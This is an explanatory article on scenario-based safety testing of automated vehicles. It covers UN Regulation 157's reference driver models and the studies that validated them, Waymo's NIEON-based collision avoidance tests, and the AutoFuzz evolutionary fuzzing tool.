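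In the example, the other car takes 0.375 seconds to leave the wandering zone, so the driver starts to brake after 0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.53 seconds. By then the ego vehicle has closed 15.3 m. It closes another 5.5 m while the deceleration builds up and 3.9 m at full braking before the two speeds are equal. The driver therefore needs a gap of at least 24.7 m when the other car starts to move over.

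### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Mattas and colleagues proposed the other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which became "Performance model 2". It represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, with a value between 0 and 1.

The model first does a sideways check, comparing the time the other car needs to reach the ego vehicle with the time the ego vehicle needs to get completely past, plus 0.1 seconds. If the first time is shorter, a collision is possible. In the example, with a gap of 41 m, the other car needs 1.6 seconds and the ego vehicle about 5, so the check detects a risk as soon as the other car starts to drift.

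The model then calculates two measures of danger from the gap. The proactive measure allows for the possibility that the other car suddenly brakes to a standstill at 7 m/s². With v for the ego vehicle's speed and V for the other car's, in metres per second, its two limits are

safe distance = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 4) − V² / (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v² / (2 × 6) − V² / (2 × 7)

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking and 6 m/s² is the hardest braking the model uses. The model subtracts a 2 m standstill margin from the actual gap before comparing it with these limits. In the example, the measure is 0 for gaps above 48.0 m and 1 for gaps below 34.5 m, and changes linearly in between. At 41 m it is 0.52, and the model brakes at 0.52 × 4 = 2.1 m/s². The competent and careful driver would not brake at that gap, because the time to collision is still 4.1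 seconds.

The critical measure assumes that the other car keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle has not begun to brake, the measure rises above 0 when the gap falls below 20 m and reaches 1 at 15.8 m. The model then brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the measure, up to 6 m/s². In either case, braking starts 0.75 seconds after the model detects the risk.

Working through the example with all three standards gives the following results.

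| Standard | Braking starts after | Smallest starting gap without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | 1.53 s | 24.7 m |
| Time-to-collision threshold | 1.45 s | 22.8 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | 18.2 m |

The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes less hard than the competent and careful driver model but can avoid a collision at a much smaller gap, because it starts braking almost 0.8 seconds earlier. If the other car is 20 m ahead when it starts to change lanes, the collision is preventable under the Fuzzy Safety Model but not under the driver model. The regulation allows authorities to take guidance from either. At 24 m, the driver model would still crash, but the binding formula requires the automated system to avoid the collision.

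### From a grid of runs to a boundary

Repeating this for a grid of combinations produces a map in which each point is one run. The regulation prints such maps for a series of ego speeds, and its researchers' software plots them with the gap on one axis and the sideways speed on the other. Runs without a collision fill the area of large gaps, and collisions fill an area of smaller gaps. The line between the two areas separates cut-ins where a collision is preventable from those where it is not.

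Mattas and colleagues used simulations of this kind to compare four models: a simulated driver based on the time-to-collision threshold, the competent and careful driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances from the driver assistance company Mobileye. They also checked the models against highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones over German motorways. They found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable cases and that the Fuzzy Safety Model classified real traffic best. Because of these results, the model went into the proposal to amend the regulation. The same team had designed the Fuzzy Safety Model, so outside checks are valuable.

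Alms and colleagues ran the Joint Research Centre's published code on their own grid. They added the driver model from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and reported the share of cut-ins that ended in a collision.

| Model | Up to 60 km/h | 70 to 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Time-to-collision threshold | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
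| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| SUMO | 3.3% | 9.9% |

At low speeds, the competent and careful driver model crashes more than four times as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model. Whether roughly one in five cut-ins on this grid counts as preventable therefore depends on which model is used. The percentages describe the grid rather than real traffic, and extending the gaps from 60 m to 100 m would lower them all by adding mostly harmless runs.

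SUMO has the fewest collisions because its simulated driver detects a lane change the moment it begins, however slowly the other car moves, and because SUMO has no proper way to represent a reaction time. Alms and colleagues had hoped to reproduce the regulation's results with SUMO and regarded the low collision rate as a shortcoming. They concluded that even a simple real lane keeping system could clearly outperform the regulation's requirements in some cases, but could not tell whether the regulators intended this.

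### Constant speed as an assumption

Glasmacher and colleagues found that the same crossing produced different collision counts depending on how they described the other vehicle's movement. De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, examined the same problem in Regulation 157. In the regulation's simplified cut-in, the other car keeps constant forward and sideways speeds until it has changed lanes, whereas real drivers speed up, slow down and steer along a curve.

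de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, took 362 cut-ins from the highD recordings. None of them came close to a crash, so the researchers simulated each one with ten different starting gaps, from 2 seconds of driving down to 0.2 seconds. That made 3,620 runs for each of the four models that Mattas and colleagues had compared. They first let the other car follow its recorded path and counted the runs that failed.

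| Model | Collisions | Time to collision below 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 457 |
| Time-to-collision threshold | 349 | 2,249 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 205 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 157 |

The competent and careful driver again has the most collisions. But the Fuzzy Safety Model now collides slightly more often than the driver built from the threshold, whereas on the German Aerospace Center's grid it collided far less often. A stricter pass/fail rule changes the order again. If a run fails whenever the time to collision drops below one second, the threshold driver fails about eleven times as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model, since it deliberately brakes late. (Collisions can outnumber these failures because the time to collision is undefined when the other car hits the ego vehicle from the side.)

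The researchers then replaced every recorded path with a simplified one and looked at whether the same runs failed. They tried seven simplifications and scored each with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of the original failures that also fail in simplified form, and precision is the share of simplified failures that were failures originally:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

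Suppose 100 recorded cut-ins end in failure, 80 simplified versions do, and 60 cut-ins fail in both forms. Recall is then 0.6, precision is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. Low recall is the greater safety concern because it means the simplified versions make dangerous situations look harmless.

Adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter brought the results closer to the recordings than assuming a constant speed, as the regulation does. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made the results much worse, because the simulated driver had less time to react and failed in situations that had been safe. The best results generally came from a statistical method that compresses the whole recorded movement into four or five numbers. Those numbers have no simple physical meaning, so an engineer would find it harder to explain why a particular run failed.

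The regulation's simplification did even worse when the car ahead braked suddenly. It assumes steady deceleration, and under that assumption many failures that occurred with the recorded braking disappeared. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending the regulation so that anyone who compares a system with a reference driver model must also justify the choice of parameters. They accept that each extra parameter makes scenario probabilities harder to estimate.

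The regulation's track tests must include cars that accelerate or brake while cutting in, but its binding formula covers only cars that hold a constant speed.

### Comparison with drivers who nearly crashed

Everyday motorway traffic contains few emergencies, so it reveals little about how a careful driver handles one. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the regulation's two driver models on real near-crashes. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins in which the driver had braked to avoid a collision, using recordings from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar.

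They removed the driver's braking from each reconstruction and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested braked. The other car followed its recorded path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision, so only those 24 could be used to test whether a model could prevent one.

The competent and careful driver model crashed in three of the 24. In the 34 events where it braked, it braked later than the real driver 27 times, and the median delay was half a second. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model's perception and reaction times stay the same however fast the other car comes over. In the constructed example, a car moving sideways at 2 m/s would enter the ego vehicle's path after 0.8 seconds, but the model would start to brake only after 1.34 seconds.

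The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events. The median difference across all events was 0.7 seconds. In five events the model braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues doubt that a competent driver would brake for every small sideways movement in the next lane. If the model brakes for a harmless movement and the other car then cuts in, the model avoids a collision that a careful human might not have avoided, and the regulation would then require better than human performance.

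The crash counts are biased in favour of the real drivers because the sample contained only events in which they had avoided a crash. But the original data had only three crashes among 685 events, so including them would have changed little. The timing results are harder to dismiss. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was probably average or somewhat less safe than average. A competent and careful driver should therefore react at least as early as these drivers did, but the regulation's model of such a driver usually reacted later.

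If the benchmark driver brakes too early, manufacturers may have to meet a standard that no human driver could, whereas if it brakes too late, a system can pass even though it crashes where an ordinary driver would not. The second error is worse for a safety regulation, which is a reason to prefer the Fuzzy Safety Model to the other model until somebody validates a better one.

### Difficulty grades and evasive steering

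Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for situations that are hard to stage, but they must show that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the track and road tests that the regulation requires for approval. Authorities use the driver models to help choose which cut-ins to stage on the track. Some of those tests must be difficult, and some must involve an unavoidable collision, to check that the system does not switch off or behave unreasonably.

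A preventable case is difficult for the competent and careful driver if avoiding the collision requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. The Fuzzy Safety Model allows finer grades. A cut-in is easy if the proactive measure stays at or below 0.85, difficult if the critical measure reaches 0.9, and medium otherwise. An authority that can run only a few track tests can use these grades to avoid choosing only easy cases.

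The Joint Research Centre has since run a test campaign with cut-ins of different grades. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) report that such tests are feasible and that the model effectively sorts preventable cases by difficulty. They also see uses for the model beyond Regulation 157. A sound ranking would be useful even if the model misplaced the boundary between preventable and unpreventable cases, because one test can be harder than another whether or not a human could pass it. The campaign therefore does not settle the Chalmers objection that the model brakes too early.

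Both driver models can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change to one of the reference models, which made the benchmark more demanding, especially when the difference in speed was large. To see why, suppose that swerving into the next lane takes two seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the swerve needs 20 m, while braking at 6 m/s² needs only 8.3 m. At 30 m/s, the swerve needs 60 m and braking needs 75 m, so only steering prevents the crash if the gap is between 60 m and 75 m.

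Steering helps only if the next lane is free. A benchmark that includes steering therefore needs at least two more parameters, the position and speed of the nearest car in that lane.

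## Waymo's collision avoidance tests: choosing 13,000 scenarios

Like UN Regulation 157, Waymo judges driving software against a reference driver model, but Waymo also uses the model to choose the test scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and how Waymo applied it before removing human drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

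The engineering society SAE International has a version of the paper dated April 2026, Kusano (2026). Its abstract is worded the same as the one posted in 2022, including the two cities given as an example, so the figures below date from 2022. The reference driver model has changed since then.

### Conflicts that someone else starts

The test covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the ego vehicle has to brake hard or swerve, such as when a driver runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. It does not cover sensor failures or conflicts that the ego vehicle starts. To look for other problems, Waymo uses hazard analysis, hardware tests and what it calls simulated deployments, in which new software drives through recorded journeys.

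Engineers sort the scenarios into safety groups by the type of conflict and the other party involved. One group covers vehicles cutting across from the side, including left turns, right turns and straight crossings. San Francisco and Phoenix had 35 groups. Waymo also pools the scenarios into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The system has to do at least as well as the reference driver model in every group, so good results with red-light runners cannot offset poor results with cyclists.

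Waymo counts collisions and serious-injury events in each group. A collision is any contact with another road user, except when the ego vehicle is stationary or the impact does not involve its front. To identify serious-injury events, software uses the speed and direction of the impact to estimate the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if that probability is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians. It is 1.5% for children because the injury data did not account for a pedestrian's age.

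The scenarios are not weighted by how common they are, so neither count measures how often the system would crash in traffic. A group of scenarios can also pass when Waymo's system does worse than the model in some of them. If the model crashes in 80 of 400 scenarios and Waymo's system in 70, the group passes even if the model avoided 20 of those 70 collisions. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, warn that a simple success ratio may be adequate for comfort functions but a poor choice for safety goals. Kusano and colleagues use many small groups to limit this problem, and they consider it impractical to require the system to beat the model in every variation.

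### NIEON, a driver who never looks away

Waymo's reference driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents someone who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. Waymo notes that nobody drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away now and then.

Unlike the UN's competent and careful driver, NIEON has a response time that depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Real traffic seldom provides a clear signal from which to time a reaction, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, so Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first surprising evidence. People at Waymo mark that moment in each scenario, and also the moment at which the surprising evidence is complete. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the model is a straight line:

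response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Waymo fitted such lines to recordings of human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. If, for illustration, the intercept were 0.4 seconds and the slope 0.6, a driver would respond after 0.7 seconds to a child who runs into the road with a ramp-up time of 0.5 seconds, and after 1.6 seconds to a car that edges out of a side road with a ramp-up time of 2 seconds.

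Raising the intercept makes the simulated driver slower and the test easier to pass. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the standard is stricter where injuries are more likely to be severe. Waymo plans to tighten both over time. Kusano and colleagues do not give the values.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes what NIEON does once it responds. Its deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², so from 10 m/s it needs about 7.4 m to stop. If it responds after 0.7 seconds, it has already covered 7 m, so it avoids anything more than 14.4 m away. It can also swerve while braking, towards a point 4 m to the side and, at this speed, 12 m ahead. The simulator tries braking alone, braking with a swerve to the left, and braking with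 a swerve to the right. It rejects swerves that leave the road or hit a kerb, and keeps the best remaining outcome. This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a human has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how it will end.

Before the conflict begins, NIEON copies the speed and path of Waymo's car, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. For example, if a parked van blocks the view, NIEON enters the conflict with the same advantage or disadvantage as Waymo's system, depending on whether that system slowed down early.

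Scanlon and colleagues tested the NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They also put Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error. In 20 of 36 potentially avoidable crashes, the system never needed an urgent manoeuvre. In the other 16, it prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's system and by 84% with NIEON. The SAE version of the study (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures.

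A difference of two collisions in sixteen cases is too small to show whether Waymo's system or NIEON is better at avoiding crashes, although Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six cases where NIEON crashed. Kusano and colleagues give more weight to the 84%, because it suggests that NIEON is a demanding standard. In one case, though, NIEON did slightly worse than the driver in the real crash. That driver was travelling just below the speed limit, whereas NIEON took over from Waymo's car at exactly the limit and could not slow down enough before the impact.

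### Where the scenarios come from

To build the list, engineers start with a fixed set of terms for describing a conflict, covering the types of road user, where they start and finish, their manoeuvres, the traffic signals and the road layout. They combine these elements and remove combinations that fall outside the operational design domain or cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars from opposite directions both turning right. They then consider complications such as a blocked view, a steep hill or a low sun.

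Next, Waymo compares the list with American crash databases to confirm that it includes every known type of crash. Police reports contain little information about the last seconds before an impact, so the company also uses dashcam footage, recordings from studies of ordinary drivers and data from its own cars. These sources also provide realistic speeds and accelerations.

For San Francisco and Phoenix, the engineers started from the scenarios they had used around Chandler. They could leave out roundabouts and roads with limits above 30 mph, but they had to add light rail crossings. To find less obvious differences, they analyzed data that Waymo's cars had recorded with test drivers on board. There were eight to nine times as many pedestrians as around Chandler. In San Francisco, the cars were 50 times as likely to meet more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. In both cities, people on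 scooters or skateboards passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often.

The engineers wrote new scenarios to match. In one, a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd into the car's path. In another, a scooter rider hidden from view by a parked pickup truck starts along a pedestrian crossing and suddenly leaves it. In a third, someone jumps off the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

Waymo stages most scenarios on a test track first. Staff act out the encounter at a safe distance while a car's sensors record it, and engineers then change the positions or speeds in simulation until the situation calls for an emergency manoeuvre. The software under test therefore has to detect a pedestrian in real, noisy sensor data rather than receive a perfect list of objects. If an encounter is too dangerous to stage or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, Waymo generates the sensor data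 artificially.

Engineers have to decide which parameters to vary. When a car pulls out of a driveway into the ego vehicle's lane, for example, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, because the conflict occurs in the nearest one. Parked cars that block the view matter, and so does a free lane to swerve into. According to Kusano and colleagues, testing every possible appearance of every object could make the set of scenarios hundreds to thousands of times larger.

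This saving depends on the engineers' judgement about what is irrelevant. Neurohr and colleagues warn that testers cannot assume a small change in a scenario has a small effect, because machine-learning software can misclassify an object after a minor change in its input. Waymo tests perception separately for this reason. It also ran the complete San Francisco and Phoenix set again in simulated light fog.

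### Scenarios that separate a quick driver from a slow one

A scenario can show which of two drivers is better only if a quicker response changes the outcome. For example, NIEON needs 14.4 m to stop from 10 m/s if it responds after 0.7 seconds, and 16.4 m if it responds after 0.9 seconds. The two settings produce different outcomes only when a pedestrian steps out between those distances. Kusano and colleagues therefore see no need to oversample scenarios in which NIEON easily avoids a collision or has no chance of avoiding one.

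To find out whether a safety group contains enough useful scenarios, Waymo varies NIEON's response time in fixed steps and compares how often the model fails at each setting. A single-proportion z-test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. With p₀ for the failure rate at one setting, p₁ for the rate at another and n for the number of scenarios, the formula is

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

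Suppose a group has 400 scenarios, and NIEON fails in 20% of them at its normal response time and in 28% when it responds more slowly. The denominator is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, so z = 0.08 / 0.02 = 4, well above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With only 40 scenarios and the same failure rates, the denominator is 0.063 and z is about 1.3. The difference could then easily be due to chance, so Waymo would collect more scenarios for the group. About 100 in total would be enough at the same rates.

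The kind of scenarios the engineers add makes a large difference. The table shows how z changes when the group of 400 doubles in size.

| 400 scenarios added | Failure rates at the two settings | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% and 28% | 4.0 |
| Same mix as before | 20% and 28% | 5.7 |
| NIEON always survives | 10% and 14% | 3.8 |
| NIEON never survives | 60% and 64% | 2.3 |

Adding only easy or only hopeless scenarios doubles the computing cost and makes the test worse at telling the two drivers apart.

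The check uses only NIEON's results, so Waymo cannot use it to favour scenarios that its own software passes. But it can overlook scenarios that NIEON handles easily and Waymo's system does not. Kusano and colleagues argue that extra easy scenarios would not affect the comparison, because NIEON and Waymo's system would have the same outcome in them. That is true only if the system never fails where an attentive person would succeed. A camera-based detector might miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume whom any driver would notice. They accept that such failures can occur and leave them to Waymo's other methods, so a pass in this test is weak evidence that the system avoids mistakes only a machine would make.

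### The results for San Francisco and Phoenix

The finished set contained more than 13,000 scenarios. The other party was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of them and a vehicle in 52%. Waymo's system met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the counts for each group, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed.

The margin matters because the same software can produce different results from run to run. In simulation, messages between parts of the driving software can arrive in a different order each time. Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times to measure the effect. The 95th-percentile change in a group's score was 1.5% of its scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six collisions. A system that beat NIEON by one or two collisions in such a group might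 lose to it in the next repetition.

Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. A specialist sat behind the wheel but let the system continue even if it was about to hit something. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, to show that the simulator did not make it slow down too early. The simulator met the requirement on collisions, and Kusano and colleagues describe its estimates as conservative. The track tests are possible only with soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, so they do not check the half of the set in which the other party is a vehicle.

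Waymo also checked whether the set was missing any scenarios. During road tests, its specialists had sometimes taken over from the system, and engineers simulated what would have happened if they had not. The engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which Waymo's car was responding to someone else. The set did not yet cover 106 of them (25%), so Waymo added scenarios for these. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not thought of.

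Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most of what the cars met on the road. They also write that repeated additions make the set converge to a representative one. Showing convergence would require the uncovered share to shrink from one review to the next, but they report only one review. The uncovered share in that review was one quarter, which is considerable given that Waymo had been building the set since 2016. The review also does not measure how well the set covers conflicts too rare to have happened during the road tests.

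### A pedestrian test that seemed to get worse

Waymo compares each release with both the previous one and NIEON. Before the launch in San Francisco and Phoenix, the new software had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. It still met the criteria, but the engineers looked into the cause.

The previous release had braked only lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new one braked earlier and harder. A hypothetical example shows how this can cause more collisions. A car 5 m long approaches at 10 m/s and is 20 m from the path of a pedestrian who will step in front of it after 2.6 seconds. If the car keeps its speed, its rear clears the path after 2.5 seconds, a tenth of a second before the pedestrian steps out. If it brakes at 3 m/s² from half a second onwards, it reaches the path after 2.8 seconds, when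 the pedestrian is standing in it, and hits them at 11 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it 2.5 m short of the path.

Waymo judged the new way of slowing down more conservative and made no changes to the software's test programme. Few people would prefer the car that squeezed past. There was only one more simulated collision than with NIEON. NIEON copies Waymo's driving until the conflict begins, so the new way of slowing down also changed the point at which NIEON started its own manoeuvre.

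Someone had to examine the individual runs to find out what had happened. An engineer looking only at the collision count would have blamed the new software for becoming more cautious, and the comparison with NIEON would have shown little change because the benchmark had changed along with the system. The method also does not estimate the risk that hard braking will cause the driver behind to run into the car.

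### One fixed set or new scenarios for every release

Waymo tests each new release on the same scenarios, apart from additions and changes in the operational design domain. It could instead use what *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) calls an adaptive algorithm to search for scenarios that are difficult for that particular release.

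Kusano and colleagues agree that adaptive sampling is useful for finding new kinds of failure, but their main objection is that it makes releases hard to compare. If a search finds 30 collisions with the old software and 45 with the new, the new software may be worse, or the search may have found more by chance. With a fixed set of scenarios, engineers can list exactly which ones changed from a pass to a failure, as they did with the pedestrians. They can also test a single software change long before a release is ready. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* makes the related point that versions of a system are hard to compare without a standard measure of how critical and how natural the test scenarios are.

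Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) take the opposing view in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*. They argue that a scenario is good or bad only for a particular system. Suppose a car changes lanes into a gap that is too small, and engineers correct the fault. When they repeat the scenario, the car stays in its lane because it now classifies the gap as too small. The car passes, but the run no longer tests a lane change, and the car may still cut in too closely elsewhere.

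Hauer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three versions of a lane-changing system. Version A planned to stay half a second behind the car in front. Version B increased this to 1.2 seconds. Version C was the same as B but adjusted its speed more gently, as a developer might do for passengers' comfort. For each version, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best scenarios found so far, ran 400 simulations in search of the worst lane change. They then tried each resulting scenario on all three versions. The table shows how many metres the car had to spare beyond the required safe distance, with negative numbers indicating violations.

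| Worst scenario found for | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Version B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Version C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Version A can come 14 m too close to the other car. But in the scenario that is worst for version C, version A has 20 m to spare, so a tester who reused only that scenario would pass version A.

The result is weaker evidence against a large fixed set of scenarios than the title suggests. A tester who kept all three scenarios would have caught both faulty versions, since the first row exposes version A and every row exposes version C. Waymo's thousands of scenarios cover many kinds of conflict, which reduces the risk of missing a fault but doesn't eliminate it. Waymo's z-test shows that the scenarios are hard enough to separate a quick NIEON from a slow one, but a scenario at the limit of NIEON's abilities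 may be far from the limit of the new software's. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) similarly criticizes test suites built by experts because testers cannot easily adapt them to stress a specific system.

Hauer and colleagues recommend keeping the logical scenarios and searching for new concrete ones each time the system changes. They accept reusing the old concrete scenarios if an engineer can show that they are still good tests, for example because the driving behaviour has not changed. Repeating the search takes many simulations. At 400 simulations per logical scenario, 13,000 runs would cover 32 logical scenarios, which is fewer than Waymo's 35 safety groups, and a single group can contain several kinds of conflict.

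A developer needs both a fixed set of scenarios, to check whether a release is better than the last one, and a search, to find where the new release fails. Waymo looks for unknown failures in its simulated deployments and other simulations, and adds the relevant ones to the set. Engineers then have to run the old release on the added scenarios too, so that the comparison stays fair.

A fixed set has another weakness, which Kusano and colleagues do not discuss. Developers who keep using the same scenarios will tend to fix the failures in those scenarios, so the score can improve faster than the driving does. Testing on scenarios withheld from developers until the final evaluation would reveal this.

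### Waymo as its own examiner

Waymo writes the scenarios, sets NIEON's response time, runs the simulator and decides whether a release is ready. The method that Kusano and colleagues describe does not require any outside body to agree to these steps. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show it is ready for deployment, and offered its own twelve criteria as a model for others. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's approval guidelines.

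One alternative is to put automated vehicles through the track tests that consumer safety programmes already use for driver assistance. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, who also work at Waymo, reports that a number of safety organisations have called for this and examines the difficulties of using such tests.

The benchmark has become easier for outsiders to inspect. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), which builds on NIEON, and the company now uses it to assess how well its system avoids crashes. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. ReD also simulates how the driver's expectations change and how the driver chooses between braking and swerving, so it does not depend on picking the best of three outcomes afterwards. ReD can anticipate a risk before a conflict begins, which NIEON cannot do because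 it copies Waymo's car until then. With ReD, nobody has to mark by hand when a situation becomes surprising, which removes one way a Waymo employee's judgement could affect the standard.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the model behind ReD. The simulated driver has a plan and keeps predicting what the other vehicle might do, assuming it will probably obey the rules. When events turn out worse than the driver expected, a measure of surprise builds up. Once it crosses a threshold, the driver drops the plan and looks for a new one. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, in a scenario where a car fails to give way at an intersection.

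All three situations involve another vehicle, so the study provides no direct evidence that the model responds like a careful human to pedestrians or cyclists, who were the other party in nearly half of the 2022 scenarios. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can now run the study's comparison themselves. To check a decision to release software, they would also need Waymo's scenarios and its results for each group.

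## AutoFuzz: searching for many different failures

Unlike grid or random sampling, a feedback-guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. If a car stopped half a metre short of a pedestrian, for example, the same scenario with a slightly faster car is a better next test than a random scenario. The software simulates a batch of concrete scenarios, scores each run by how close it came to a failure, keeps the closest ones and alters them to make the next batch. It repeats this until the computing budget runs out. Many such searches use a genetic algorithm, including the one Hauer and colleagues ran on their lane-changing system.

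### A genetic algorithm with two parameters

In this constructed example, the ego vehicle starts 40 m from a crossing. Its speed can range from 5 to 15 m/s, and a pedestrian steps directly into its path after 0 to 8 seconds. The software reacts one second later and brakes at 6 m/s². The score is how far short of the pedestrian the car stops or, if the car has already passed the crossing when the pedestrian steps out, how far past it the car is. A lower score is closer to a failure.

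| Run | Origin | Speed | Pedestrian steps out after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 6 m/s | 1 s | 25 m to spare |
| B | Random | 12 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m to spare |
| C | Random | 8 m/s | 2.5 s | 6.7 m to spare |
| D | Random | 14 m/s | 4 s | Already 16 m past |
| E | Speed from B, time from C | 12 m/s | 2.5 s | Collision |
| F | Speed from C, time from B | 8 m/s | 0.5 s | 22.7 m to spare |
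| G | C with a later pedestrian | 8 m/s | 3 s | 2.7 m to spare |
| H | B with a higher speed | 13 m/s | 0.5 s | 6.4 m to spare |

The first batch is random. The algorithm selects B and C, which have the lowest scores, as parents of the second batch. It creates runs E and F by swapping the parents' values (crossover), and runs G and H by slightly changing one value each (mutation). Crossover produces a collision by combining the faster car with the later pedestrian. The third batch would build on E and G.

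The search found a collision within eight runs, but random sampling would probably have done so too. Collisions occur in about 23% of this parameter space, so eight random runs have about an 88% chance of including at least one. A guided search is worth using only if it does better than random sampling with the same number of runs.

Run E is also a poor discovery because the pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead of a car that needs 12 m to stop, even if it brakes at once. Likewise, braking at 6 m/s² would not prevent 45% of the collisions in this space, even if the car reacted instantly. Further collisions at 12.1 m/s or 2.6 seconds would be near-duplicates of run E.

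### Generating valid scenarios

In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) present AutoFuzz, a program designed to find many different failures rather than the same one repeatedly. AutoFuzz treats the driving system as a black box. It sets up the scene, runs the simulator and uses only what happened in the simulation.

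Random changes can produce a scenario that makes no sense, which the simulator wastes time on before rejecting. AutoFuzz avoids this with a grammar, a set of rules that the researchers derived from the simulator's programming interface. The grammar lists the objects a scenario can contain, the fields that describe each object and the values each field can take. Users can narrow the ranges and add conditions, for example that one vehicle's target speed must be at most half of another's. If a new scenario breaks a condition, AutoFuzz draws new values for it.

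In one of the logical scenarios, the ego vehicle is about to turn right when the car ahead slows down or stops. The scenario has 26 parameters, including the road's friction, the weather, and a pedestrian's type, position, direction and speed. Another parameter, the trigger distance, sets how close the ego vehicle must be before the pedestrian starts walking, and ranges from 10 to 50 m. The car ahead accounts for 14 of the parameters, including its colour.

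A small change to one parameter can decide the outcome. In one example, the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian hidden behind the car ahead when that car is moving at 3 m/s. At 4 m/s, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian earlier and stops. At 2 m/s, it sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop anyway. A search that assumes neighbouring scenarios have similar results could easily miss this collision.

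### Predicting which runs will fail

AutoFuzz scores runs numerically because pass/fail results alone could not guide the search until it found its first failure. For collisions, the score is a weighted sum of the impact speed, the smallest distance to another object and how close that object was to the centre of the camera's view. For cars that leave their lane or the road, AutoFuzz uses the distance to the opposite lane, the distance to the road's edge and the deviation from the planned route.

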